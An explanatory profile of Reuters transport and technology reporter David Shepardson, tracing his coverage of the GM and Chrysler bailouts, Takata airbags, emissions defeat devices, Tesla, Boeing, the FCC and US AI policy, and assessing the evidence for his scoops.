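# David Shepardson's career at The Detroit News and Reuters

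## What did Shepardson do at The Detroit News?

David Shepardson worked for The Detroit News until October 2015, and by the end of his time there he ran its Washington bureau. He now reports from Washington for the news agency Reuters, where he covers the federal regulation of transport, aviation, telecommunications and technology. Insurance Journal's *Articles by David Shepardson* lists stories on a US agency's questions to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, on a senator's quarrel with the Federal Communications Commission, and on an emergency plan by the Federal Aviation Administration.

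Regional newspapers keep bureaus in Washington, usually small ones, to cover the federal decisions that affect their readers, and Detroit has had more of those decisions than most cities. The federal government writes the safety and fuel-economy rules for the carmakers that employ much of the region, and in 2008 and 2009 it lent them the money to stay open. Even Ford, which sought no bailout, won $5.9 billion from an Energy Department programme to retool 13 plants, according to The Detroit News' *Obama heralds US auto turnaround* (2015). The paper has kept reporters in Washington since Shepardson left. Detroit Regional Chamber's *Chad Livengood* describes the paper's politics editor as leading a team there and in Lansing, the state capital.

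There is no reliable date for when Shepardson joined the paper, became bureau chief, or held any assignment before Washington. He was in the Washington bureau by 21 October 2009, when his story *Inside the Chrysler, GM rescues* appeared with "Detroit News Washington Bureau" under his name. That story and one from January 2015 end with the same Washington telephone number, which suggests that he stayed in the bureau between those dates. He was identified as bureau chief in a September 2014 radio interview and in the memo announcing his move to Reuters, but he may have held the title for years before the interview.

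### The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler

General Motors (GM) and Chrysler survived the winter of 2008–09 on federal loans. On 17 February 2009, both companies sent plans to the Treasury that were supposed to show how they could become viable again, and a task force under the new president, Barack Obama, reviewed them.

On 30 March, hours before Obama was due to announce his decision on GM and Chrysler, *Obama forces Wagoner out at GM* (Tierney and Shepardson, 2009) reported that GM's chairman and chief executive, Rick Wagoner, had stepped down at the administration's request. GM confirmed the change just after midnight. The story also reported that GM would get working capital for 60 days while it drew up a harsher plan, and that Chrysler would get 30 days to complete an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat. The task force thought that GM still had too many nameplates and that its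 new electric car, the Chevrolet Volt, would probably cost too much to succeed at first. GM had lost $82 billion since 2004. It had received $13.4 billion from the government and wanted up to $16.6 billion more. David Cole, who chaired a car-industry research centre in Ann Arbor, told the paper that the government had to show "a visible form of sacrifice".

The U.S. Treasury published the findings as *Obama Administration New Path to Viability for GM & Chrysler* (2009), which went further than a change of chief executive. The administration judged that Chrysler could not survive alone. The government would consider providing up to $6 billion more if Chrysler closed the Fiat deal in time, but would otherwise provide no further money. The document also raised the possibility of using bankruptcy law "in a quick and surgical way" for both companies, so that a court could clear away old debts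 while the factories kept running.

This was formally only a suggestion, since an out-of-court agreement remained possible, but the conditions made one hard to reach. Chrysler, for example, had to extinguish most of its secured debt and all of its unsecured debt and equity, except what it owed suppliers, and its lenders had little reason to agree. In late May the Southeast Missourian reported that GM's bondholders had refused to swap their bonds for a small stake in the company. Chrysler was already in Chapter 11, the form of US bankruptcy in which a company keeps operating while a court settles its debts. GM followed on 1 June, with $2 billion in cash against $172.8 billion in liabilities, according to Autoblog (2013).

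The paper's work on these events won the 2010 Gerald Loeb Award for breaking news. The Loeb Awards, run by the UCLA Anderson School of Management, are a leading US prize for business journalism. Talking Biz News' *More Loeb winners* (2010) gives the entry's title as "GM, Chrysler Nudged Toward Bankruptcy" and names Christine Tierney, Shepardson and Gordon Trowbridge as the winners. The citation doesn't specify what each of them contributed.

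Shepardson kept reporting on how close Chrysler had come to closing. In October 2009 he interviewed Steven Rattner, the financier who had been Obama's chief adviser on the car industry. Fortune magazine published Rattner's own account on the same day, and Shepardson's story draws on both, distinguishing what Rattner "wrote" from what he "told The News". Much of the descriptive detail comes from Fortune, including the executives' private lift at GM headquarters and Rattner's contempt for the company's finance department. The interview was most informative about Chrysler, which Rattner called the hardest decision of all. He recalled that key members of the task force had met in mid-March in the office of Larry Summers, the president's senior economic adviser, and split 4–4 on whether to save the company.

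One opponent, Austan Goolsbee of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that Chrysler's collapse would remove excess capacity from the industry, strengthen GM and Ford, and reduce the sum the government needed to save GM. Rattner conceded to Shepardson that this might well have been right as a laboratory experiment. But he said the task force was dealing with people's lives, and nobody in the room was brave enough to lose 300,000 jobs in one day when there was an alternative "that's not stupid".

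The Detroit News also published a longer reconstruction, *The inside story of the GM, Chrysler bailouts*, based on interviews with more than a dozen insiders over two months. Among other things, it disclosed that in April 2009 officials had spent two weeks on a plan for GM to take over Chrysler's best assets and keep a third of its factories open. They dropped the plan because it was too late, too complicated and would have eliminated too many jobs. The Truth About Cars' *DetN Bailout Report* (2009), from a website that had been following the bailout closely, credited a Detroit News investigation with some of the most important details of how the rescue began, such as that Wagoner and two GM directors approached the Treasury on 13 October 2008. This is good evidence about the paper's coverage, but it is unclear how much of the work was Shepardson's.

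More than five years later, Shepardson returned to the Chrysler decision in an interview with Obama, who had made it. Obama spoke to the paper by telephone for 15 minutes late on 6 January 2015, the day before a visit to a Ford plant in Wayne, Michigan, where he planned to celebrate the industry's recovery. Other reports had described the split among his advisers, but Shepardson noted that Obama had never discussed it in significant detail.

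Obama's account is warmer than Rattner's. In 2009 Rattner had mainly emphasized what a collapse would cost. Obama said that Fiat's proposal was "plausible enough", and that Chrysler's workers were "hungry enough and dedicated enough", to make the company worth a bet. Both accounts can be true, though Obama was on his way to a car plant and had an obvious reason to dwell on the workers. He also confirmed that some advisers had suggested GM and Ford would be healthier if Chrysler died, which was the substance of Goolsbee's argument, though he didn't name Goolsbee.

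Obama acknowledged that the government had recovered all but $9.3 billion of the $85 billion bailout, but said his administration had got back $70 billion on the $57 billion it invested. Shepardson pointed out in the story that these figures excluded the first $25 billion, which the Bush administration had provided in its last weeks. When asked whether the Bush administration was to blame for the losses, Obama declined to "second guess" its officials.

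### Defects and recalls

The other large part of the car beat in Washington was safety, where the main institution was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety rules and oversees recalls. The agency looks for signs of defects in owners' complaints, crash reports and manufacturers' data. If it sees a pattern, it can open a formal investigation and demand documents and answers from the company. Shepardson still reports on new investigations for Reuters, and one of his stories in Insurance Journal is about an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas. Investigations can take a long time and don't always lead to a recall. In December 2024, Insurance Journal carried his report that NHTSA would extend an inquiry into airbag inflators and not seek an immediate recall.

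The manufacturer normally starts a recall by filing a report that declares a defect and identifies the vehicles or parts affected. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after a hearing. The company may fight the order in court, which can take a long time, so the agency has good reason to press for an agreement first.

In September 2014, a House committee published a severe analysis of NHTSA's failure to spot GM's ignition-switch defect, and Shepardson explained it on Michigan radio. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. By then the defect had caused 19 deaths, according to Michigan Public's *House report says NHTSA failed to spot GM defect*. Shepardson told listeners that the agency had "ample information to have discovered this problem in 2007" but did not. The committee complained that NHTSA misunderstood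 how vehicles worked, lacked accountability and failed to share information.

In that interview he was interpreting a public document for a Michigan audience, which is a large part of the job for a regional paper's Washington reporter. The interview is not evidence of a scoop. The Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) honoured five New York Times reporters for investigating the defect. SABEW's *2014 BIB Winner’s list* credits them with revealing failings by GM, its suppliers and the regulators.

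Shepardson did report the news first on Takata, a Japanese airbag maker. Takata's inflators used ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can degrade with heat and humidity and then explode with too much force, throwing metal fragments into the car. By May 2015 the toll was six deaths and more than 100 injuries. Ten carmakers had recalled about 17 million vehicles since 2013, but Takata would not declare its parts defective and, according to *Takata Airbag Recall Doubles To Nearly 34M*, questioned NHTSA's authority to order it to conduct a recall. From 20 February the agency fined the company $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate because, according to International Business Times' *Air Bag Maker Takata Corporation Issues Largest US Product Recall In History*, it had dumped millions of documents on the agency and left it to work out which were useful.

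Takata gave in on Tuesday 19 May 2015, and Shepardson reported the news before the company announced it. *Coverage* (Hester, 2015), a round-up of that week's reporting, quotes the opening of his story, which says Takata "will announce Tuesday" that an estimated 33.8 million vehicles were defective. He expected the largest US recall of any consumer product, ahead of the 31 million bottles of Tylenol that Johnson & Johnson recalled in 1982 after a poisoning scare. He also reported that the recall would take the legal form of four defect reports, covering both driver's and passenger's side inflators.

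The official announcement confirmed Shepardson's reporting. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015) put the total at nearly 34 million vehicles and confirmed that Takata had filed defect reports. The company also accepted a consent order, a binding settlement with the regulator, which, according to MPR News' *Takata agrees to declare air bags in nearly 34M vehicles defective* (2015), required it to cooperate fully with the investigation. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said at the press conference that Takata had until then refused to acknowledge any defect, according to the transcript from NHTSA (2015).

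Reuters' hiring memo credits Shepardson with breaking this news, and this time a competitor supports the claim. International Business Times wrote that day that The Detroit News had first reported the announcement, citing an anonymous official in Washington. Kedmey and Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Airbag supplier Takata to declare defects in 33.8 million vehicles*, credited several US officials speaking to "Detroit Motor News", presumably a mistaken name for the same paper. Sillers (2015), in *Japanese manufacturer Takata expands defective airbag recall*, quoted The Detroit News directly on the four defect reports. In the version of the story that Hester quotes, Foxx himself confirms the decision. These attributions differ slightly, probably because the paper updated its story as more officials talked.

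However, Shepardson was ahead by hours at most, on news that the government was going to release that Tuesday anyway. The Associated Press also had the figure before the announcement, from "a person briefed on the matter", as Fox Business' *AP Source* shows. A Reuters item from the same day, included in DeBord's *Takata will declare 33.8 million vehicles defective due to exploding airbags*, credits only "various media outlets". His report was still a scoop on a story that the whole car press was chasing.

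### The SABEW awards

The memo reproduced in *Reuters adds two to DC bureau* (Roush, 2015) also mentions SABEW awards for coverage of the GM and Chrysler bailouts and for coverage of the city of Detroit's bankruptcy. The award for the bailout coverage remains unconfirmed, as the memo is the only source for it.

Shepardson did win a prize for covering Detroit's bankruptcy, but the memo needs some corrections. He shared two first prizes, not one, and both were for work done in 2014. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, but SABEW's *2013 Best in Business Honorees* lists other newspapers as that year's breaking-news winners. Shepardson, Robert Snell and Chad Livengood won the 2014 breaking-news prize for a story on Detroit's settlement with its fiercest holdout creditor. The judges liked how the three found the drama in a legal story that was "potentially quite dull". Shepardson shared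 the second prize, for explanatory journalism, with Livengood, Daniel Howes, Gary Heinlein, Christine Ferretti and Brian J. O'Connor for a series called "Bankruptcy and Beyond".

Both prizes were in Division 1 of the newspaper categories, where the other winners included The Virginian-Pilot and The Des Moines Register. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal competed in Division 3, so The Detroit News won against other regional papers. As with the Loeb, Shepardson shared the prizes with colleagues, which the memo doesn't mention. The Detroit News's only individual winner in the newspaper categories that year was Howes, for his columns.

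## Why did Reuters hire him, and how has his beat changed?

Kevin Krolicki, who ran the Washington bureau of Reuters, announced Shepardson's hiring to his staff on 25 October 2015 in a memo that Roush published the same day. Shepardson was to cover regulatory policy "with a focus on technology and telecommunications". Krolicki wanted him to report on how decisions in Washington affected the growth of companies such as Amazon and Uber. Krolicki did not assign him the car industry in the memo, although it was the subject Shepardson knew best.

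Krolicki didn't explain why he chose Shepardson, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. He mentioned the awards, the Takata scoop and the Obama interview, and wrote that Shepardson needed no introduction to "those of us who have competed against him on the auto beat". Reuters had had to credit other outlets on the Takata story, and because it sells fast news, it had an obvious reason to hire a reporter who gets it first. Shepardson had also spent at least six years watching federal agencies investigate companies and negotiate with them, experience that was probably useful for covering industries other than cars.

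He was one of two newspaper reporters Krolicki hired that day. The other was Jonathan Landay, who came from the Washington bureau of McClatchy, a chain of regional papers, to cover national security.

### From a regional paper to a wire agency

Unlike The Detroit News, whose readers were in Michigan, Reuters is a wire agency with no home city. It supplies stories to other news organisations to publish and to financial clients, who may trade on them within seconds.

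Reuters stories republished by news outlets sometimes show signs that they were also written for financial customers. In one of Shepardson's stories in Insurance Journal, about General Motors cutting electric-vehicle production and 1,200 factory jobs, the company's name is followed by "GM.N", the Reuters code for its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. In Detroit the lost jobs would have been the main point of such a story, but a trader in London may care mainly about what the cuts mean for the shares.

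The work is also faster. In his memo, Krolicki described a "Washington Speed Team" as essential to reporting the day's biggest stories first. Shepardson had his own beat and wasn't joining that team, but agency beat reporters also tend to publish the main fact at once and add the rest later.

His coverage of two White House memoranda on artificial intelligence, on 7 April 2025, is a good example. He wrote an early version and a later one, where a newspaper reporter with an evening deadline might have written only the later one. What appears to be the first version was very short. It reported that the White House budget office was ordering agencies to appoint chief AI officers, described one of the memoranda, and noted that it rescinded a 2024 order. The later version, *Expanding AI use, White House orders agencies to develop strategies* (Shepardson, 2025), came with a note telling clients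 that he had added the second memorandum and some background in paragraphs 3 to 12. It also moved the end of the Biden-era orders up to the opening sentence.

Other outlets present Shepardson's Reuters stories in their own ways. Telecomlive, an Indian trade magazine, added one of its own bylines above his. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the same story with a photograph of the White House. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, lists him as a "contributor" on its author page, *David Shepardson*, although the stories there are from Reuters and the page identifies him as a correspondent for Thomson Reuters, the agency's parent company. One headline on the page refers to "Democrat Senators", where Reuters would normally write "Democratic". His politics therefore shouldn't be inferred from where his stories appear or from the headlines other people put on them.

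### Cars stayed on the beat

Less than three months after Krolicki's memo, Shepardson co-wrote an article about the Detroit auto show with Paul Ingrassia, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for covering General Motors at The Wall Street Journal. *Detroit’s Auto Industry Has Changed, But Not The Way Washington Planned* (Shepardson and Ingrassia, 2016) compared the industry Obama had hoped to create through the bailout with the one he was about to see at the show.

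The carmakers had record US sales and profits in 2015. But cheap petrol had produced those profits by raising demand for pickups and sport utility vehicles, which made up nearly 70 percent of GM's sales. Obama had wanted a million plug-in cars on American roads by 2015, but there were about 490,000, and their sales had fallen by 6 percent in the past year. The average new car sold in December got 24.9 miles per gallon, which was 4.8 more than in October 2007 but slightly less than in August 2014.

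A year earlier, Shepardson had reported Obama's own account of the rescue in The Detroit News. In the Reuters analysis, he and Ingrassia tested part of that account against sales figures. They also noted that Obama's target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025 depended on his successor, because the government had until April 2018 to decide whether the last years of the standards were feasible. That month, the Trump administration decided that the standards were too strict. Shepardson still covers such disputes. In 2026 he reported that the federal government was suing California over its rules on greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles.

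The largest car story of his first year at Reuters was the settlement of Volkswagen's diesel scandal. Volkswagen had admitted in September 2015 that its diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In June 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States. About $10 billion was for buying back or repairing some 475,000 cars and compensating their owners, and the rest was for reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and California all took part in the case, so it suited a reporter who covered both regulators and cars.

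Shepardson also reported on the suspected use of the same kind of software, a defeat device, at Fiat Chrysler, whose rescue he had covered. Fortune's *David Shepardson* lists his June 2017 report that the EPA had suspected the company as early as 2015.

Shepardson also did the job Krolicki had described. In August 2017 he reported that Amazon's $13.7 billion purchase of Whole Foods had cleared a major hurdle. He covered the fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules to enforce it, then repealed them in 2017. The Benton Institute's *David Shepardson* includes his story about trade groups for Alphabet, Facebook and Amazon asking an appeals court to restore the rules.

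But his transport stories still often involved technology companies. Transport Topics' *Latest News Updates From David Shepardson* lists one about the Federal Aviation Administration proposing to fine Amazon over a hazardous shipment, and another, from June 2017, about federal plans to revise the guidelines for self-driving cars. In the summer of 2021, he covered a safety investigation of Mercedes-Benz vans that Amazon used for deliveries, and a $950,000 settlement between the city of Washington and Getaround, a car-sharing company. His old subject and his new one had partly merged, which is probably the main reason he never stopped covering cars.

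His later title reflects this. Reuters Events' *Road Transport USA 2026*, the programme of a trucking conference, lists him as "Global Transportation Reporter" for an interview with Jonathan Randall, the president of Mack Trucks. The programme's heading is dated 2026 but its agenda is dated 2025, so he may have had the title by June 2025. It is unclear when Reuters gave it to him. The title doesn't describe all of his work, since he has continued to cover telecommunications and technology.

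### Tesla and Boeing

On 16 August 2021, Shepardson and Hyunjoo Jin reported that US regulators had opened a formal safety investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering, braking and accelerating under a driver's supervision. In the story, which Insurance Journal carried, they called Autopilot a "driver assistance system". The term is accurate because the driver has to stay alert, though the product's name may suggest otherwise.

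NHTSA had found 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or a similar feature hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and covered about 765,000 cars, nearly all the Teslas sold in the United States since the 2014 model year. The agency upgraded the inquiry in June 2022, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Readers of the first report learned of the investigation more than two years before the recall.

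Shepardson also covered the National Transportation Safety Board that autumn, which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't order a recall. In October 2021 he reported that the board's head had criticised Tesla's test version of more advanced self-driving software. In November, according to iTnews' *Latest News*, he reported that the board had closed its inquiry into a fatal Tesla crash in California without taking action.

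His aviation coverage followed Boeing through two crises. The first began when two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model. According to iTnews, Shepardson reported in April 2019 that an FAA panel had found Boeing's software upgrade "operationally suitable". The review continued until November 2020, when the FAA let the aircraft carry passengers again.

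The second crisis began on 5 January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. On 28 February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to fix what it called "systemic quality-control issues". Shepardson's report in Insurance Journal opened with the demand and the deadline, and added that the FAA had met with Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, for all of the previous day.

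When the FAA demanded a plan from Boeing, it had already barred the company from increasing production of the MAX. Boeing receives most of an airliner's price on delivery, so the limit gave it a strong reason to satisfy the agency. Boeing presented its plan at the end of May, and the FAA kept the limit in place for more than a year afterward.

### The FCC and the airwaves

The FCC decides who may use the public airwaves and run telephone networks in the United States. In April 2019, Shepardson reported that it was about to block China Mobile from offering services there. In October 2021, according to iTnews, he reported that it had revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's US unit on national security grounds. China Telecom then asked a court to stop the FCC, which he also covered.

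His telecommunications and aviation coverage overlapped at the end of 2021. AT&T and Verizon had bought rights at an FCC auction to use certain frequencies for 5G mobile service. These were close to the frequencies used by radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Pilots rely on altimeters when landing in poor visibility, and the FAA feared interference.

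In early December, Shepardson reported a government warning that 5G could force flights to divert. At the start of January, he reported that the heads of AT&T and Verizon had rejected a request to delay the service and offered temporary safeguards instead. Two days later, he reported that President Biden had welcomed a deal under which the companies waited two more weeks. The dispute was between two industries with separate regulators, and Shepardson already covered both regulators.

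A television station that gives airtime to a candidate for office generally has to offer rival candidates an equal opportunity, but the law exempts genuine news interviews, and talk shows had long relied on that exemption. In January 2026 the FCC warned talk shows not to assume that they qualified. It then opened an inquiry into ABC's "The View" after James Talarico, a Senate candidate from Texas, appeared on the programme. In February the comedian Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS's lawyers had kept his interview with Talarico off the air.

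According to the headline of Shepardson's report in The Daily Signal, a Trump official denied censoring Colbert's interview, but the government was investigating "The View". The investigation matters for judging the denial. The FCC licenses the stations that carry network programmes, so a broadcaster may drop an interview to avoid an inquiry even if no official has told it to.

### Paying airport workers

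Some of his transport stories are about what happens when Congress fails to approve funding. Federal law then forbids most spending, but employees whose work protects life or property must keep working and wait for their pay, as air traffic controllers had to during the shutdown of autumn 2025. As staff shortages worsened, the FAA planned to cut flights by 10 percent at major airports, and Shepardson reported that airlines had cancelled more than 2,200 flights on one Sunday.

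Funding for the Department of Homeland Security, which employs the officers who screen airport passengers, lapsed again in mid-February 2026. Shepardson reported that the department had ordered emergency payment for 50,000 airport workers, and later that Trump had promised to sign an order to pay all of its employees. In his opening sentence, he wrote that Trump "would soon sign" the order, since Trump had only announced it, and explained that Congress had still not agreed on funding. Readers could therefore see that Trump was trying to pay employees without the usual approval from Congress, and that the lapse was not over.

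### Artificial intelligence

AI has become a regular part of Shepardson's technology coverage, though he writes less about it than about transport. Most of these stories are about which government, if any, should regulate AI.

The April 2025 memoranda covered the government's own use of AI. They required agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact uses and to write a policy on generative AI, which produces text and images. Shepardson described the Biden-era orders they replaced as "intended to place safeguards on the technology". In the statement from the White House (2025), Lynne Parker, a senior science official, welcomed the removal of "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Readers could learn the purpose of the old orders from Shepardson's description, but not from Parker's remark.

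On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from Trump's tax and spending bill. Morgan and Shepardson (2025), in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, explained that the Senate's version was narrower than an outright ban. States could have kept regulating AI, but those that did would have been unable to draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

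Morgan and Shepardson also explained how the vote became so lopsided. The day before, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and let states protect children online and artists' voices, as long as they didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She then abandoned it and offered the amendment that killed the provision. Google and OpenAI had supported taking the issue away from the states, while 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* confirms the count, but names the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, ahead of Blackburn. Morgan and Shepardson gave more space to Blackburn and her change of position.

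The idea came back within a year. On 4 June 2026, Courtney Rozen and Shepardson reported on a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Miami Herald republished their story as *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. The draft would stop states from regulating AI model development but let them regulate how people use the technology. A trade group for large technology companies praised it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that it would leave oversight mostly to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to provide any, and that it did nothing about discrimination, fraud or deepfakes.

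Rozen and Shepardson also reported the White House's actions on AI alongside the draft. Trump had signed an order that week asking leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests, which agencies would have up to 30 days to carry out. The previous December, he had said he would withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too restrictive.

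As far as is known, Shepardson has not publicly stated his view on AI. Reuters' Trust Principles, which date from 1941, commit the agency to independence and freedom from bias, and its reporters generally do not share their opinions on the subjects they cover.

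## What supports his reputation for regulatory scoops?

The claim that Shepardson is prolific is separate from the claim that he is first with the news. Regulators announce most decisions to everyone at once, so a reporter could write several stories a day without ever having a scoop.

### How much he writes

By March 2026, Shepardson had written at least 622 stories for Reuters, based on his author archive at Insurance Journal, a trade publication that reprints some Reuters stories. The archive had 62 full pages of ten stories and a last page of two. The oldest stories date from about the start of 2016, soon after Reuters hired him, so the site has carried roughly five of his stories a month.

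The count of 622 is slightly higher than the number of separate stories. One page of the Insurance Journal archive lists the same story about Google twice, and another lists stories about Kentucky suing Volkswagen in both March and April 2016. If every page had one duplicate, the true figure would be about 560. Shepardson also shared some of the bylines, including one with three other reporters on a November 2021 story about Republican opposition to President Biden's vaccine rules for businesses.

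However, 622 is much too low as a count of everything he has written for Reuters. Insurance Journal mostly runs stories that matter to insurers, such as recalls, crashes and lawsuits. Journalist.net, a directory that compiles reporters' work from public sources, lists 11 of his stories that The Independent, a British news site, ran in March 2026 alone. One was about Delta Air Lines suspending its special services for members of Congress, and another was about a lawsuit over the sale of TikTok's US business. Three events have two entries each, so the list covers eight subjects. It was a busy month, with airport security officers going unpaid, but eight is still more than Insurance Journal's monthly average. His total for Reuters may well be several thousand, though there is no public count to confirm it.

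Much of this work is useful reporting on public events that any reporter in Washington could have covered. The ten entries that Insurance Journal lists between 18 March and 27 June 2016 include two on Kentucky's lawsuit, as well as coverage of an FBI bulletin about hackers and cars and of how many miles Americans had driven.

### A letter on a public website

A reporter can get a scoop by noticing something in a public filing, obtaining documents the government has not published, or persuading officials to describe a decision before they announce it. Readers can check a public filing themselves, but they usually can't verify what an unnamed official said.

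Shepardson found one of his best-known early exclusives for Reuters in a public filing. In *U.S. tells Google computers can qualify as drivers*, Shepardson and Lienert (2016) reported on 9 February that NHTSA would accept the artificial intelligence system piloting Google's self-driving car as its driver under federal law. Reuters labelled the story "Exclusive", meaning only that no other outlet had reported it, since NHTSA had already posted its decision letter on its website that week.

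Federal safety standards often refer to "the driver", for instance when they specify who must be able to reach a control or see a warning light. Google was designing a car with no human driver, and on 12 November 2015 it asked NHTSA how the standards would apply. In its reply of 4 February, NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, rather than anyone in the car.

This did not mean that Google could start selling the car. Some standards require particular equipment, such as a foot-operated brake, even if the driver is a computer. Sege (2016) pointed out the next day in *Self-Driving System Can Count As Car 'Driver,' Agency Says* that Google might have to ask for exemptions or a change in the rules. Shepardson and Lienert had covered this too. In *Software Qualifies as a Driver, Says U.S. Safety Agency*, the version that Insurance Journal carried, Lienert and Shepardson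 (2016) warned that rewriting the rules could take months or years.

In March 2026, according to Journalist.net, Shepardson reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was asking NHTSA to exempt up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels from eight safety standards. Earlier petitions of this kind, including General Motors', had often stalled.

The letter confirming the Google story was five days older than Reuters' report, and any competitor could have read it. IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* credited Reuters with the news and quoted the letter directly. The story was a scoop, but it depended more on attention and some knowledge of vehicle law than on inside access.

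### Emails from the EPA

On 16 June 2017, Shepardson (2017) reported in *EPA Suspected Fiat Chrysler Was Using ‘Defeat Device’ in 2015* that regulators had told the company of their suspicions in November 2015. He was the story's only author. His evidence was emails between the company and the EPA, which were not public until Reuters requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act requires federal agencies to release records on request, with certain exemptions.

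The EPA and California's air regulator had already made the accusation publicly in January 2017, and it covered 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. Shepardson (2017), in *U.S. Government Sues Fiat Chrysler Over Excess Emissions*, had also reported the Justice Department's lawsuit on 23 May. The emails showed that officials had been pressing the company for more than a year. Without that information, they could seem to have hurried to act before they left, because the EPA accused the company in the last days of the Obama administration.

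The car website Jalopnik also obtained the emails under the act and quoted them at length in *The U.S. Government Suspected Fiat Chrysler Of Diesel Cheating*. Cheers & Gears, a site for car enthusiasts, credited both outlets. Shepardson's story is good evidence that he looks for government records, but it was not an exclusive.

The emails largely support his report. On 7 January 2016 Byron Bunker, who ran the EPA's vehicle compliance programme, complained to Fiat Chrysler about the "unacceptably slow pace" of efforts to explain the high emissions. He added that one of the company's emission controls appeared to him to break the rules on defeat devices. Four days later Mike Dahl, a Fiat Chrysler executive, asked the EPA to reserve judgment and referred to concerns that EPA staff had raised at a meeting on 25 November 2015.

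In the passages that Jalopnik quoted, the words "defeat device" appear only in January 2016, while Dahl said the November meeting was about "concerns". Unless other emails were more explicit, the 2015 date in Shepardson's headline may therefore be partly an inference. The inference is reasonable, given what Bunker wrote six weeks after the meeting.

The company didn't dispute that the emails were genuine. It told Jalopnik that they showed it had been "meaningfully engaged" with the EPA, and denied any deliberate scheme to cheat. It settled the government's civil claims in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing, but in 2022 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge over the same vehicles.

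### Decisions that officials have not announced

At The Detroit News, Shepardson got the Takata story from officials just before the government announced it. At Reuters, he has reported some corporate deals early. On 5 November 2021, Insurance Journal carried his report with Eric M. Johnson that Boeing's shareholders were close to settling a lawsuit over the safety of the 737 MAX. Three days later, it carried his report of the proposed $237.5 million settlement. It is unclear who told Shepardson and Johnson about the talks.

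According to Journalist.net, Shepardson reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that United Airlines' chief executive, Scott Kirby, had proposed to President Trump that United merge with American Airlines. Both airlines declined to comment, and American's shares rose. The report was about Kirby's proposal, so it could be right even if the airlines never merged.

But no exclusive about AI or chip policy can be firmly credited to him. Reuters published several in 2025 and 2026 that relied on unnamed sources, and the known bylines are those of his colleagues. He co-wrote a story about AI oversight with Alper and Shah, probably in May 2026, but it is not known to have been an exclusive.

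The most likely example of such a scoop is a Reuters story from early August 2026, *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*. It cited four people who said that the FCC was preparing to bar imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, which move data through fibre-optic cables in data centres. Shepardson has covered the FCC for years and may have worked on the story, but his authorship is unconfirmed. Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year. It is unclear whether they have done so, so the report cannot yet be checked against the outcome.

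A report by another Reuters journalist, Jody Godoy, is a better test of how such stories turn out, because the government eventually published the policy. On 19 November 2025 Godoy saw a draft executive order targeting state AI laws. Reuters' *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025) reports that under the draft, the attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department would find ways to withhold broadband money from some states. A White House official told Godoy that any discussion of orders before their announcement was speculation.

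Two days later, Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025), by Karen Freifeld, cited two sources as saying that the White House had put the draft on hold. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) records that Trump signed an order on 11 December. The order kept both the task force and the threat to broadband money. Both Reuters reports were right when they appeared, and the draft was a good guide to the final order.

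Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary tests of AI models changed more between the first report and the signing. On 20 May 2026, Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw reported that Trump was expected to sign it as soon as the next day. Their sources said it would ask developers to give the government their models 90 days before release. Trump postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could make the United States lose its technological lead. The order he signed on 2 June allowed at most a month for review, according to Newsday (2026). The sources were right that an order was coming and would be voluntary, but wrong about the day and the length of the review.

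### The argument over unnamed sources

Critics of this kind of reporting worry that officials use it. An official can leak a plan to find out who objects, and if the reaction is bad, the administration can drop the plan and say it was never serious. An opponent of the plan can leak it to stir up resistance before it is final. Readers generally can't tell which has happened, because explaining the source's motive might reveal who the source was.

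Denials often don't help readers much in deciding whom to believe. *Trump’s semiconductor tariff plan likely delayed, officials say* (2025), a November Reuters report by Laurie Chen, Trevor Hunnicutt and Jeffrey Dastin, cited four unnamed people on a possible delay to tariffs on imported chips. A White House official, also unnamed, replied "That is not true" but would not say which part was untrue.

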